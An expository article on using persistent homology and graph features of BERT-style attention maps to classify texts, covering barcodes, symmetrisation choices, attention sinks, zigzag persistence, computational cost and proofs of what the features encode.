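# Topological features of transformer attention maps for classifying text

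## Attention maps, graphs and persistent homology

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, computes tables of weights as it processes a text. Each table, called an attention matrix or attention map, records how much every piece of the text draws on every other piece. Each table defines a graph, with the pieces of text as points and the weights as the strengths of the links between them. Depending on how strong a link must be to count, the graph may split into separate clusters and its links may form loops. Persistent homology, a method from the mathematical field of topology, describes these features systematically.

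In *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021) computed features of this kind from BERT, a Google language model, and trained a simple classifier on them to tell machine-generated text from human writing. To their knowledge, nobody had applied topological methods to a transformer's attention maps before. Researchers have since used such features to judge whether sentences are acceptable, to look for traces of syntax and to flag answers that a source does not support. The approach is still niche. In *Unveiling Topological Structures from Language*, Uchendu and Le (2024) found 95 papers on topological methods in language processing, most of them unrelated to attention. Researchers do not yet know whether the features reveal how the model works or only summarise its attention well enough for a classifier.

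### How attention works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018), has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. It also adds two kinds of token that don't represent words but matter a great deal for the graphs. A classification token comes at the front of every input, and a separator token comes at the end and between the two halves of a paired input.

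The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a small network that processes each token separately. Information therefore moves between tokens only through attention. For this reason, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, consider attention a natural place to look for how a model processes its input.

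The calculation inside a head goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of token i's query with token j's key and divides it by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then exponentiates these scores and rescales them so that they sum to one over all j:

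aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. The weights aᵢⱼ for all pairs of tokens form the attention matrix. Take an invented text of four tokens, A to D, and suppose that one head gives this matrix:

| Token | draws on A | on B | on C | on D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | .70 | .20 | .05 | .05 |
| B | .60 | .20 | .15 | .05 |
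| C | .10 | .50 | .30 | .10 |
| D | .40 | .10 | .20 | .30 |

Each row sums to one. Token C takes half its input from B, .30 from itself and .10 each from A and D. The matrix is not symmetric, because B's weight on A is .60 while A's weight on B is only .20.

The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so every text yields 144 attention matrices. BERT is an encoder, so each token can draw on tokens to its left and right. A decoder, the design used in the GPT models, lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. It sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which leaves zeros above the diagonal of the matrix. Devlin and colleagues chose BERT's base size to match the first GPT and describe the two models as nearly identical apart from this mask. Barbero and colleagues note that decoders are now by far the more common type among large language models.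 Much of the topological work, however, uses BERT and its relatives.

Attention matrices can come from a frozen or a fine-tuned model, and the choice affects how to interpret them. Devlin and colleagues pre-trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text, mainly by having it predict hidden tokens. A frozen model keeps its pre-trained weights. A fine-tuned model has had further training on labelled examples of the task, usually with all of its weights free to change. If a feature taken from a frozen model separates acceptable from unacceptable sentences, then pre-training alone produced the difference. In a fine-tuned model, the labels have already shaped the attention, so the feature may partly reflect the fine-tuning. Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, experimented with both frozen and fine-tuned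 models. AlMarri (2026), in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, used only a BERT already fine-tuned on 8,551 labelled sentences.

### Chains, stars and sinks

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through BERT and recorded the attention of each of its 144 heads. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than half of their attention on the previous token. Five others, in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6 (two of them in layer 2), do the same with the next token. The graph of such a head is a chain linking adjacent tokens.

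Many other heads put most of their weight on a single kind of token, and then the graph looks like a star. The centre is rarely an interesting word. In early layers it tends to be the classification token, in middle layers the separator, and in deep layers full stops and commas. Between layers 6 and 10 more than half of all the attention goes to separators. If the heads spread their weight evenly, a token that occurs twice in 128 positions would get about 1/64. (There are also heads, mostly in the lower layers, that come close to spreading evenly and give no word more than about a tenth.)

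Cherniavskii and colleagues graphed the attention of two BERT heads on the sentence "There is snowing today." The strongest links form a chain in head 11 of layer 1 and a star around the separator token in head 9 of layer 9.

Clark and colleagues suspected that a head puts most of its attention on a separator token when the head's function does not apply. For example, head 10 of layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and attention from tokens that are not nouns goes mostly to the separator. To check this, they measured how much BERT's prediction loss changes when each attention weight changes slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator also becomes high, changing that attention has very little effect on the loss, so a large attention weight need not mean a large effect.

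The same thing happens in decoders, usually at the first token, and it got its present name there. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for a token that collects a large share of attention although it means little. High attention alone does not make a token a sink. In their survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) emphasize the mismatch between how much attention the token gets and how little it contributes.

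The usual explanation is the softmax. Each row has to sum to one, so a token's attention must go somewhere even when no other token is relevant. In a decoder, the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to, which makes it the easiest place for the model to learn to put this spare attention. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the opening tokens matters. When Llama-2-13B kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book in memory, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose to 5,158. Perplexity was 5.40 when the model kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, and 5.60 when line breaks replaced those first four, so position accounts for nearly all of the effect.

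Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than .3 of the attention on average. (Token A in the invented matrix averages .45 and would pass.) By this measure, 77% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and 99% of those in LLaMA3-8B have a sink. When the input was random tokens, the figure for LLaMA3-8B was still 91%. They also trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights do not have to sum to one, and no sinks appeared. This is good evidence for the softmax explanation, though softmax is probably not the only cause. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to the interaction of a learned bias in the queries, the way the first layer transforms the position signal, and structure in the matrix that produces the keys.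 Disrupting any of these weakens, removes or moves the sink. The paper also mentions architectures with little or no sink.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they keep a deep model from blending its tokens together until they are indistinguishable. In a typical prompt to Llama 405B, almost 80% of the attention goes to the first token. They also describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. The first token's value vector is the shortest of all, so the head adds almost nothing when it attends there.

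Attention sinks make it harder to classify texts by their attention graphs. If a head forms a star around the first token even on random input, most of its graph's shape has little to do with the text. Any differences between texts must then come from the strength of the star and the remaining attention weight.

### From one cut-off to all of them

The attention matrix has two weights for each pair of tokens, one per direction, but the standard topological tools require a single number. Combining the two weights is called symmetrisation. Cherniavskii and colleagues take the larger weight, and AlMarri takes the mean. Both then subtract the result from 1, so that a strong link becomes a short distance. In the invented matrix, B attends to A with weight .60 and A attends to B with weight .20, so taking the larger weight gives a distance of .4. The same steps give .5 for B–C, .6 for A–D, .8 for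 C–D, and .9 for both A–C and B–D.

Suppose we count only links stronger than some cut-off weight. At a cut-off of .55, the graph has one link, A–B, and falls into three pieces. At .45 it has two pieces, at .3 it has one, and at .15 it is in one piece and contains a loop, although the text and the head are the same throughout. Kushnareva and colleagues name this instability as the main difficulty in building attention graphs, and it is an old problem with weighted networks in general. Petri, Scolamiero and colleagues (2013) point out in *Topological strata of weighted complex networks* that any choice of threshold loses some properties of the original network.

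Using every threshold avoids having to choose one. The method starts with the tokens and no links, adds the links in order from strongest to weakest, and keeps the whole sequence of graphs. Each graph contains the one before it, and this nested sequence is called a filtration. According to the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), adding the strongest links first is the usual choice for graphs. Some authors describe the same sequence in reverse, starting with the full graph and removing the weakest links first.

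The analysis tracks components and loops along the filtration. A component is a set of tokens connected by links, directly or through other tokens, with no link to any token outside the set. A loop is a path of links that returns to its starting point. The Betti number β0 is the number of components, and β1 is the number of independent loops, meaning that loops made by combining other loops are not counted. For a plain graph with V tokens and E links, β1 = E − V + β0.

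There is a complication with loops. Three tokens that all link to one another form a triangle, and by the formula every triangle is a loop. Large attention graphs contain enormous numbers of them. The common remedy is to fill triangles in, as if someone had laid a tile over the three links. (Larger groups in which every token links to every other get the same treatment, which makes no further difference to β0 or β1.) A loop then counts only as long as there is a hole in it that tiles do not cover. For the four tokens the filtration goes like this:

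| Distance reached | Links added | β0 | β1, plain graph | β1, triangles filled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| .4 | A–B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| .5 | B–C | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| .6 | A–D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| .8 | C–D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| .9 | A–C, B–D | 1 | 3 | 0 |

At distance 0 each token is its own component, so four components are born. The link A–B appears at .4 and merges two of them, so one dies. Another dies at .5 and a third at .6. The last component never dies, and most authors leave it out, so a text of n tokens has n − 1 finite component lifetimes. The link C–D appears at .8, when its tokens are already connected by the route D–A–B–C, so it closes the loop A–B–C–D instead of merging components. At .9 the two diagonals appear, tiles cover the inside, and the loop dies. Without the tiles, the loop would never die and the diagonals would add two more loops.

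The barcode is the list of these lifetimes, each drawn as a bar from birth to death. H0 contains the bars for components, which here have lengths .4, .5 and .6. H1 contains the bars for loops, here a single bar from .8 to .9. The three links that ended the H0 bars form the tree that joins all four tokens by the strongest available links. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020) gives a similar example of a loop in ordinary geometry, in which the four corners of a square with sides of length 1 produce a loop at 1, when the sides appear, and lose it at √2, when the diagonals appear.

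The length of a bar is the range of thresholds over which a feature persists. People who use the method on noisy data tend to treat long bars as structure and short ones as noise. By that standard, the loop in the example is a weak feature, since its bar has length 0.1.

Bar lengths depend on the conventions used, so they are not comparable between studies with different conventions. Chazal and Michel (2017), in *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis*, warn that the choice of distance may be critical. Symmetrising the invented matrix by the mean keeps the links in the same order but changes the H0 bars to .6, .675 and .775, and the loop then runs from .85 to .925. In a decoder, one of the two weights is always zero, so the larger one is the other weight and the mean is half of it.

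Sinks have a clear effect on a barcode. Suppose that every token puts at least .8 of its attention on the first token, and that the attention map is symmetrised by taking the maximum. All the tokens are then in one component by distance .2, so no H0 bar is longer than that. Two other tokens can link to each other only at .8 or later, when both are already linked to the first token. Their link therefore completes a triangle immediately, and no loop opens. The two heads from Cherniavskii and colleagues fit this pattern, since the star has no H1 bar and the chain has one.

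### Classifiers, scores and the question of mechanism

To use barcodes in a classifier, researchers reduce each one to a few numbers, such as the total or average length of its bars, and join the numbers from all heads into one list of features. The classifier is usually logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the text belongs to a given class. Probing uses a similar small classifier to test whether a model's internal quantities contain information about some property of the input, such as the depth of a sentence's syntax tree.

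Three scores recur in the results. Accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines true and false positives and negatives as (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)). It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance. ROC AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between accuracy and MCC matters most when one class is larger. In AlMarri's test of acceptability judgements, a rule that calls every sentence acceptable has an accuracy of .693 on one set of sentences but an MCC of 0.

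A good score shows that the attention graphs of the two classes differ in some way that the features capture. AlMarri argues that whether the features also explain the model must be assessed separately. Stars, for example, have been interpreted in two ways. Kushnareva and colleagues read a star as a head that gathers the meaning of a sentence from all its words equally, and a chain as one in which each token's meaning depends on the tokens to its left. Clark and colleagues read a star around the separator as a head that has no function to perform on that text. The barcode can't be used to decide between these readings of a star, because it is computed from the attention weights alone, without the value vectors they multiply. A star therefore has the same bars whether its central token has a long value vector or a very short one.

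The weaker claim, that topological features are a useful summary of attention, needs only good scores on new texts, ideally better than those from simpler summaries. The stronger claim is that the shape of the graph plays a part in what the model computes. Supporting it would require showing that changing the shape changes the model's output, and ruling out that a simpler quantity, such as the average weight on the separator, explains the change.

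## The features computed from attention graphs

A classifier such as logistic regression needs the same number of inputs for every text, but attention matrices grow with the text. Each of the 144 heads' matrices has 100 weights for a ten-token sentence and 10,000 for a 100-token paragraph. Computing the same set of summaries from every matrix gives each text a list of the same length, in which each position always holds the same summary of the same head.

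BERT processes sentences in batches and pads the shorter ones with empty tokens, so AlMarri first deletes the padding's rows and columns, keeping the classification and separator tokens, and rescales each remaining row to sum to one. After symmetrising by the mean and computing the H0 bars, AlMarri takes ten numbers from the bar lengths: their mean, standard deviation, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, maximum, sum and entropy (a measure of how evenly the total length is spread over the bars). For the invented matrix of tokens A to D, with bars of .6, .675 and .775, these numbers are, in order, .683, .072, .615, .638, .675, .725, .755, .775, 2.05 and 1.093. The 144 heads together give 1,440 numbers per sentence. Before fitting the classifier, AlMarri rescales each feature using its mean and spread over the training sentences.

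Most other studies compute more kinds of summary. The set that later work builds on comes from Kushnareva and colleagues and has three families.

### Counts at fixed thresholds

For the first family, Kushnareva and colleagues fix a few thresholds in advance and keep the links whose weight is at least the threshold. They compute β0 and β1 from an undirected graph, which joins two tokens if the weight in either direction reaches the threshold (equivalent to symmetrising by the maximum). They also count the links, strongly connected components and simple directed cycles in a directed graph, which keeps the direction of each link. In a strongly connected component, a directed path leads from any token to any other. A simple directed cycle returns to its starting token without visiting any other token twice, so two tokens linked in both directions form one.

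For the four-token matrix, leaving out each token's link to itself, the counts are:

| Threshold | β0 | β1 | Directed links | Strongly connected components | Directed cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| .25 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| .15 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| .1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 6 |

At a threshold of .25, the four tokens form one connected component but four strongly connected components, because no two tokens attend to each other. At .15, the links A–B and B–C run both ways, so A, B and C are strongly connected. D attends to A and C, but no token attends to D at that strength, so D remains a separate strongly connected component.

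Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya (2022), in *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need*, use only β0 and β1 at six thresholds, which gives 12 numbers per head and 1,728 per text. They point out that in a plain graph, without filled triangles, the Betti numbers at every threshold determine the barcode. Every component's bar starts at 0 and a loop's bar never ends, so each drop in β0 marks the end of a component's bar and each rise in β1 marks the start of a loop's bar. With only a few thresholds, the reconstruction is coarse. The β0 column above shows that two bars end by distance .5 and the third between .5 and .75, but not that their lengths are .4, .5 and .6.

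The same paper describes this representation as having fewer dimensions than BERT's own. If that means the 768 numbers in BERT's vector for one token, the claim is true of a reduced version that uses the 12 best heads (144 numbers), but not of the version that uses all 144 heads.

### Summaries of the barcode

The second family avoids the choice of thresholds, at least for most of its features. For each head, Kushnareva and colleagues compute the H0 and H1 barcodes and record the sum, mean and variance of the bar lengths, the number of bars, the birth and death of the longest finite bar, and the entropy. They also count the bars that are born or die before or after some set threshold. If bar i has length ℓᵢ and the lengths add up to L, the entropy is

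E = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = ℓᵢ / L

Entropy is highest when all the bars are equally long. The example's H0 bars under the maximum (.4, .5 and .6) have a sum of 1.5, a mean of .5, a variance of .0067 and an entropy of 1.085, just below the upper limit for three bars (log 3, or 1.099). H1 has one bar of length .1, so its sum and mean are both .1 and its variance and entropy are 0.

Cherniavskii and colleagues write H0S for the sum of the H0 bars and H0M for their mean, and these two features recur throughout the literature. Each H0 bar is 1 minus the weight of one link in the tree that joins all the tokens, called the spanning tree. If the tree's weights add up to M, then for n tokens

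H0S = (n − 1) − M and H0M = 1 − M / (n − 1)

In the example, M is .6 + .5 + .4 = 1.5, which gives an H0S of 1.5 and an H0M of .5. (Kushnareva and colleagues give the sum as 128 − M for texts of 128 tokens. This is correct if the component that never dies is also counted, as a bar of length 1.) A low H0M means that strong links are enough to connect the whole text. Both features can be computed from a spanning tree, without using homology.

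The H1 summaries do require it, and they use a different definition of a loop from β1 in the first family, although the same feature vector contains both. Kushnareva and colleagues count β1 on the plain graph but compute the barcodes with Ripser++, which fills in triangles. At threshold .1, the example has a β1 of 3, but its H1 barcode has no open loop.

### Distance to ideal patterns

The third family of features compares each attention graph with five ideal graphs, based on the chains and stars that Clark and colleagues found in BERT. Every token attends to the previous token in the first ideal graph, the next token in the second, the classification token in the third, the separators in the fourth, and the commas and full stops in the fifth. Cherniavskii and colleagues add a sixth, in which each token attends to itself.

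To measure how far a head is from a pattern, write both graphs as tables A and A′, with a 1 wherever there is a link and a 0 elsewhere. The distance is

d = ‖A − A′‖ / √(‖A‖² + ‖A′‖²)

Here ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For tables of zeros and ones, the formula divides the number of links found in only one of the two graphs by the sum of the two graphs' link counts, then takes the square root. The distance ranges from 0 for identical graphs to 1 for graphs with no links in common.

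Suppose that A in the example is the classification token. The ideal star then has four links, one from each token to A, including A's link to itself. At threshold .5 the head has three links: A to itself, B to A and C to B. The head and the star share two links, so three of their combined seven (three plus four) are unshared, and the distance is √(3/7) = .65. The head also shares two links with the previous-token chain (B to A, C to B, D to C), but the chain has only three links, so the distance is smaller, √(2/6) = .58. At threshold .25, the same head on the same text is closer to the star (.63) than to the chain (.75). Kushnareva and colleagues consider this dependence on the threshold useful because they expect the threshold at which a pattern appears to carry linguistic information.

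### Which features are topological

Few of these features are strictly topological. Topological properties don't depend on how a graph is drawn or how finely its links are divided. The number of links is not topological, because placing an extra point in the middle of a link raises it by one while leaving β0 and β1 unchanged. Strongly connected components and directed cycles depend on the direction of the links, which is not part of the graph's shape as a space. The barcode summaries do come from homology, though bar lengths also depend on the strength of the attention. The pattern distances are the least topological, because they depend on which token comes first and which tokens are commas, whereas renumbering the tokens changes none of the other features.

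The names used in the literature don't make clear which features are topological. Kushnareva and colleagues call the first family "topological features", although three of its five counts are not topological. Cherniavskii and colleagues use the label TDA, for topological data analysis, for a classifier that receives all three families at once, so a high score for that classifier alone doesn't show that topology was responsible.

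Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova (2023), in *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?*, extend the set with two features of the undirected graph, computed at fixed thresholds. The matching number is the size of the largest set of links that have no token in common. Chordality is a yes-or-no feature. A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more links has a shortcut, meaning an extra link between two of its tokens. They illustrate both with the sentence "John sang beautifully", whose attention graph in one head is chordal and has a matching number of 2. (On the directed side they use the average number of links per token alongside the older counts.)

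In the four-token example, the graph is chordal at thresholds .5, .25 and .1, but not at .15, where the loop A–B–C–D has no diagonal. Of the four thresholds, .15 is also the only one at which the H1 barcode has an open loop, because filling in the triangles of a chordal graph never leaves a loop open. The matching number can distinguish some graphs that have the same Betti numbers. For example, a chain of four tokens and a star of four tokens both have β0 = 1 and β1 = 0, but the chain has a matching number of 2 and the star has 1.

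Proskurina and colleagues expected chordality to reflect groups of subject, verb and object, and the matching number to reflect segments such as subordinate clauses. These are guesses, and the definitions don't guarantee either. The matching number they compute can also be too low, because they search for the largest matching greedily. On the example at threshold .25, a greedy search that starts with the strongest link, A–B, uses up both middle tokens of the chain C–B–A–D and returns 1 instead of 2.

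### Barcodes as images

Sums and means discard most of a barcode. Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, keep more of it by turning each barcode into a small picture, called a persistence image. Each bar becomes a point whose horizontal coordinate is its birth and whose vertical coordinate is its death. A smooth bump, a two-dimensional Gaussian, then replaces each point, so that a bar that shifts slightly changes the picture only slightly. Finally, a grid divides the picture into cells, and the value of each pixel is the total height of the bumps over its cell:

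pixel(R) = ∫ over R of Σᵤ w(u) φᵤ(z) dz

In this formula R is the cell, u runs over the points, φᵤ is the bump centred on u, and w(u) is a weight that can emphasise some parts of the picture, such as long bars. The researcher chooses the width of the bumps, the grid and the weight function. The advantage is that every text yields images of the same size, however many bars it has. Perez and Reinauer stack the images from all heads and feed them to a convolutional network, a kind of neural network common in image recognition. They chose the network's design in a search of 500 trials.

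They build the barcodes from three filtrations:

- *Ordinary* adds links from strongest to weakest and never fills triangles, so Perez and Reinauer set the deaths of all loops to 1. Each head gives an H0 and an H1 image, 288 per text.
- *MultiDim* uses the same order but fills triangles. It also tracks cavities, which are hollow spaces enclosed by triangles, so each head gives three images and each text 432.
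- *Directed* keeps the arrows and fills a triangle only if its sides do not form a directed cycle. It also gives 432 images.

Each Ordinary image is in effect a smoothed one-dimensional histogram, of deaths for H0 and of births for H1. All H0 bars are born at 0, so their points lie on a vertical line, and all H1 bars die at 1, so their points lie on a horizontal line. In the example, the H0 points are (0, .4), (0, .5) and (0, .6), and the H1 points are (.8, 1) and (.9, 1), the second occurring twice. The births and deaths of loops can both vary only when triangles are filled, as with the single H1 point (.8, .9) under MultiDim.

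### Four ways to symmetrise

The Ordinary and MultiDim filtrations need one weight per pair of tokens. Perez and Reinauer compare four rules for getting it under the Ordinary filtration. Their effect on the four-token example, with triangles filled, is considerable:

| Rule | Weight of A–B | B–C | A–D | C–D | H0 bars | H1 bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | .60 | .50 | .40 | .20 | .4, .5, .6 | .8 to .9 |
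| Mean | .40 | .325 | .225 | .15 | .6, .675, .775 | .85 to .925 |
| Minimum | .20 | .15 | .05 | .10 | .8, .85, .9 | none |
| Product | .12 | .075 | .02 | .02 | .88, .925, .98 | .98 to .995 |

With the maximum, a link is strong if either token attends strongly to the other. The minimum requires attention in both directions, so D now attaches to C instead of A, because C and D attend weakly to each other while A barely attends to D. The loop also disappears. The product favours mutual attention too, and it pushes nearly all distances towards 1.

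Perez and Reinauer conclude that the choice of how to combine the two attention weights between a pair of tokens is "not crucial" for the classifier's performance. Their results support this better for the maximum and the mean than for the product. On film reviews, with BERT fine-tuned for four passes through the data, the product had an accuracy of 54%, compared with 89% for the maximum. The classifier network had been designed on a different dataset, but with one designed for the reviews, the product was still almost 13 points behind. All these results come from BERT, an encoder. In a decoder, the minimum and the product are useless because one of the two weights is always zero, so every pair of tokens would be at distance 1.

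### Loops that persist across layers

All the features so far treat each head separately and vary the threshold. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) instead follows the attention graph across layers to detect answers that a language model has made up. It builds one graph per layer by averaging the attention matrices of all heads in the layer and keeping the top 10% of the weights as links.

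From one layer to the next, some links appear and others vanish. An ordinary filtration can't connect these graphs because it only adds links, but zigzag persistence allows links to be both added and removed. Between each pair of neighbouring layers, Samaga and colleagues insert the union of the two graphs, which contains the links of both. Going from layer 1 to the union only adds links, and going from the union to layer 2 only removes them. Each bar records the layers through which a feature survives rather than a range of thresholds. The tokens are the same in every layer, and Samaga and colleagues track only the loops.

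Suppose layer 1 has the four links of the loop A–B–C–D, and layer 2 has the same links except that B–D replaces C–D. The union of the two layers has five links and two independent loops. The original loop is in the union but not in layer 2, which lacks C–D, so its bar ends. The loop A–B–D first appears in the union and continues in layer 2, so it starts a new bar. If layer 2 had also kept C–D, the first bar would have continued.

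Samaga and colleagues convert the bars into a persistence image of 32 by 32 pixels, a Betti curve (the number of loops present at each of 32 points along the sequence) or a single entropy value. They pass the result to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They hypothesize that loops in factual answers last for many layers, while made-up answers produce many short-lived loops. In the main experiments, however, they discard bars shorter than five layers as noise, which removes many of the loops they associate with made-up answers.

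The construction also brings back a fixed cut-off: it keeps 10% of the weights, so every layer of a text has about the same number of links. Since β1 = E − V + β0, the number of loops in a layer then depends almost entirely on how many components the layer has. The zigzag adds information on which loops carry over from one layer to the next. Samaga and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the heads may hide a strong signal from a single head.

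### What the features cost

Computing any of these features requires the attention matrices, which take on the order of n²d + nd² steps per head for n tokens and vectors of d numbers. The H0 features add little to this. Cherniavskii and colleagues note that Prim's algorithm finds the spanning tree in about n² steps, and that Kruskal's, which their software uses, takes about n² log n. Counting components takes time proportional to the number of links and tokens, and the formula then gives β1 with almost no further computation. The pattern distances are also quick to compute. Proskurina and colleagues say the same of chordality and their greedy matching number.

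Loops in the barcode (H1 bars) and directed cycles take far longer to compute. Cherniavskii and colleagues describe both as exponential in the worst case. This is right for directed cycles, because their number can grow exponentially, and Proskurina and colleagues stop counting at 500. It seems too pessimistic for H1 bars, which require only points, links and triangles. Samaga and colleagues cite a bound of about N^2.37 steps for N such pieces. That is still a lot of computation, since a complete graph on 512 tokens has 130,816 links and more than 22 million triangles.

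Measured times show the same gap. For a 512-token text and all 144 heads, Cherniavskii and colleagues needed 2.41 seconds to compute H0M and 94.5 seconds to compute RTD, a score for comparing two attention graphs that requires an H1 barcode on twice as many points. The gap is smaller for short sentences. On a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs, H0M took 2.4 hours in total and RTD took 15.7 hours. When they computed all three families of features for their acceptability classifiers, the barcodes took 70% of the time, the threshold counts 24% and the pattern distances 6%.

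When Perez and Reinauer used the Ordinary filtration, producing the images and classifying a sentence took about twice as long as BERT's own prediction. It took 20 times as long with MultiDim and 70 times as long with Directed, which they ran on only one of their four datasets. Some of this time was due to the software, since the slowest step was drawing the images from the barcodes, which their library could not do on a GPU. Using fewer features or attention heads can also save time. Kushnareva and colleagues found that leaving out directed cycles and H1 bars makes the computation much faster and lowers accuracy only slightly, and Cherniavskii and colleagues got satisfactory results from fewer than 40 of the 144 heads.

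## What the features provably keep and lose

Each feature is a fixed function of an attention matrix, so we can prove some facts about what it can encode that hold for any model and any text. The proofs are short and mostly standard graph theory. Several show that a topological feature amounts to a count or maximum of attention weights, which matters when judging whether a classifier works because of topology.

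### Components and the spanning tree

The H0 bars have the same lengths as the links of the spanning tree. When links are added from shortest to longest, each link that joins two separate components merges them and ends one H0 bar at that link's length. A link between two tokens that are already connected leaves H0 unchanged. Kruskal's algorithm for finding the spanning tree goes through the links in the same order and keeps exactly those that join two components, so the links that end bars are the links of the tree.

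This fact is old and elementary. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024), a study of which sets of points share a barcode, states it as a lemma and describes it as widely known. *Graphical Model-based Inference on Persistent Homology* (2025) uses it to pair every finite bar with one link of the tree. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) gives the argument step by step, but it describes Kruskal's algorithm and calls it Prim's.

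Those three works deal with points in space, where a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Attention distances often break that rule. Suppose the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the larger of the attention weights between them. If A and C both put .9 of their attention on B, each is .1 from B, but they are at least .9 from each other. AlMarri points out that the result doesn't depend on the rule. The proof uses only the order of the links.

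The H0 barcode thus contains very few of the weights. A text of 128 tokens has 8,128 pairs, and the barcode records the distances of 127 of them. The other pairs affect the barcode only if their weights become large enough to replace a link in the tree. In the invented four-token matrix, the tree is C–B–A–D. If D's weight on C rose from .20 to .35 and its weight on itself fell by the same amount, the bars would still be .4, .5 and .6.

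### Loops and the count of links

The same procedure proves the formula for loops in a graph without filled triangles. At the start there are V components and no loops. Every link that joins two components lowers β0 by one, and every other link closes a loop and raises β1 by one. After E links,

E = (V − β0) + β1, so β1 = E − V + β0

For a given text, V is the same at every threshold. Once β0 is known, β1 adds only the number of links above the threshold, which is to say the number of token pairs with at least that much attention between them. This applies to half of the features in the 2022 paper on Betti numbers by Kushnareva and colleagues. Because the formula is linear, a logistic regression on β0 and β1 can represent exactly the same rules as one on β0 and E − V. (The fitted rules may still differ a little, since such classifiers usually penalise large coefficients.)

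The Betti numbers at all thresholds determine the barcode of a plain graph. This barcode is only a sorted list of the graph's distances, divided into those whose edges joined components and those whose edges did not. In the example, it lists six distances, and the edges at three of them (.4, .5 and .6) joined components.

When triangles are filled in, H1 depends on how the links are arranged as well as on how many there are. H0 stays the same, because a triangle only covers tokens that are already connected. For example, four tokens and four links can form a square, or a triangle with the fourth token attached to one corner. As plain graphs, both have β0 = 1 and β1 = 1. Filling in the triangle removes the second graph's only loop, so its β1 falls to 0, while the square's β1 stays at 1.

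Once triangles are filled in, the Betti numbers also no longer determine the barcode, as Kushnareva and colleagues noted in 2021. One loop that lasts from .5 to .8 gives the same β1 at every threshold as a loop from .5 to .6 followed by another from .6 to .8. If any part of the barcode captures much more than simple statistics do, it is most likely H1 with filled triangles, which is also the slowest part to compute.

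### Each token's strongest link

At least n/2 of the n − 1 bars in the H0 barcode equal 1 minus some token's maximum weight. When the filtration reaches a token's strongest link to another token, the token has no other links yet and is still a component of its own. The link therefore joins two components and belongs to the tree. (If two links tie for strongest, this holds for the one that comes first.) A link can be the strongest for at most two tokens, the ones it connects, so n tokens have at least n/2 different strongest links, and each produces one bar.

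In the example, the strongest link is A–B for both A and B, B–C for C, and A–D for D. These three links make up the whole tree, so every bar corresponds to some token's strongest link. The same is true of any head in which every token's strongest link goes to an attention sink.

The exceptions are the bars that connect clusters. Suppose tokens A and B have a link of weight .8, tokens C and D do too, and all other links have weight .1. The bars are then .2, .2 and .9. The first two come from each token's strongest link. Only the third requires looking beyond individual tokens, since it measures how weakly the two pairs are connected. A text of n tokens has at most n/2 − 1 such bars, reaching that number only if its tokens first form pairs.

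Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, give this proof for a related measure. Neural persistence summarises the H0 bars of a graph built from a network's trained weights, rather than from its attention to a particular text. They also use maxima to bound the measure from below, and their argument carries over to attention. Write m for the weight of a token's strongest link. Choose one token and hang the tree from it. Every other token then has exactly one link leading up towards the chosen token, and the weight of that link can't exceed the token's own m. Hence

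H0S ≥ Σ (1 − m), summed over all tokens except the chosen one

In the example, the strongest links have weights .6, .6, .5 and .4. Leaving out A gives .4 + .5 + .6 = 1.5, which equals H0S.

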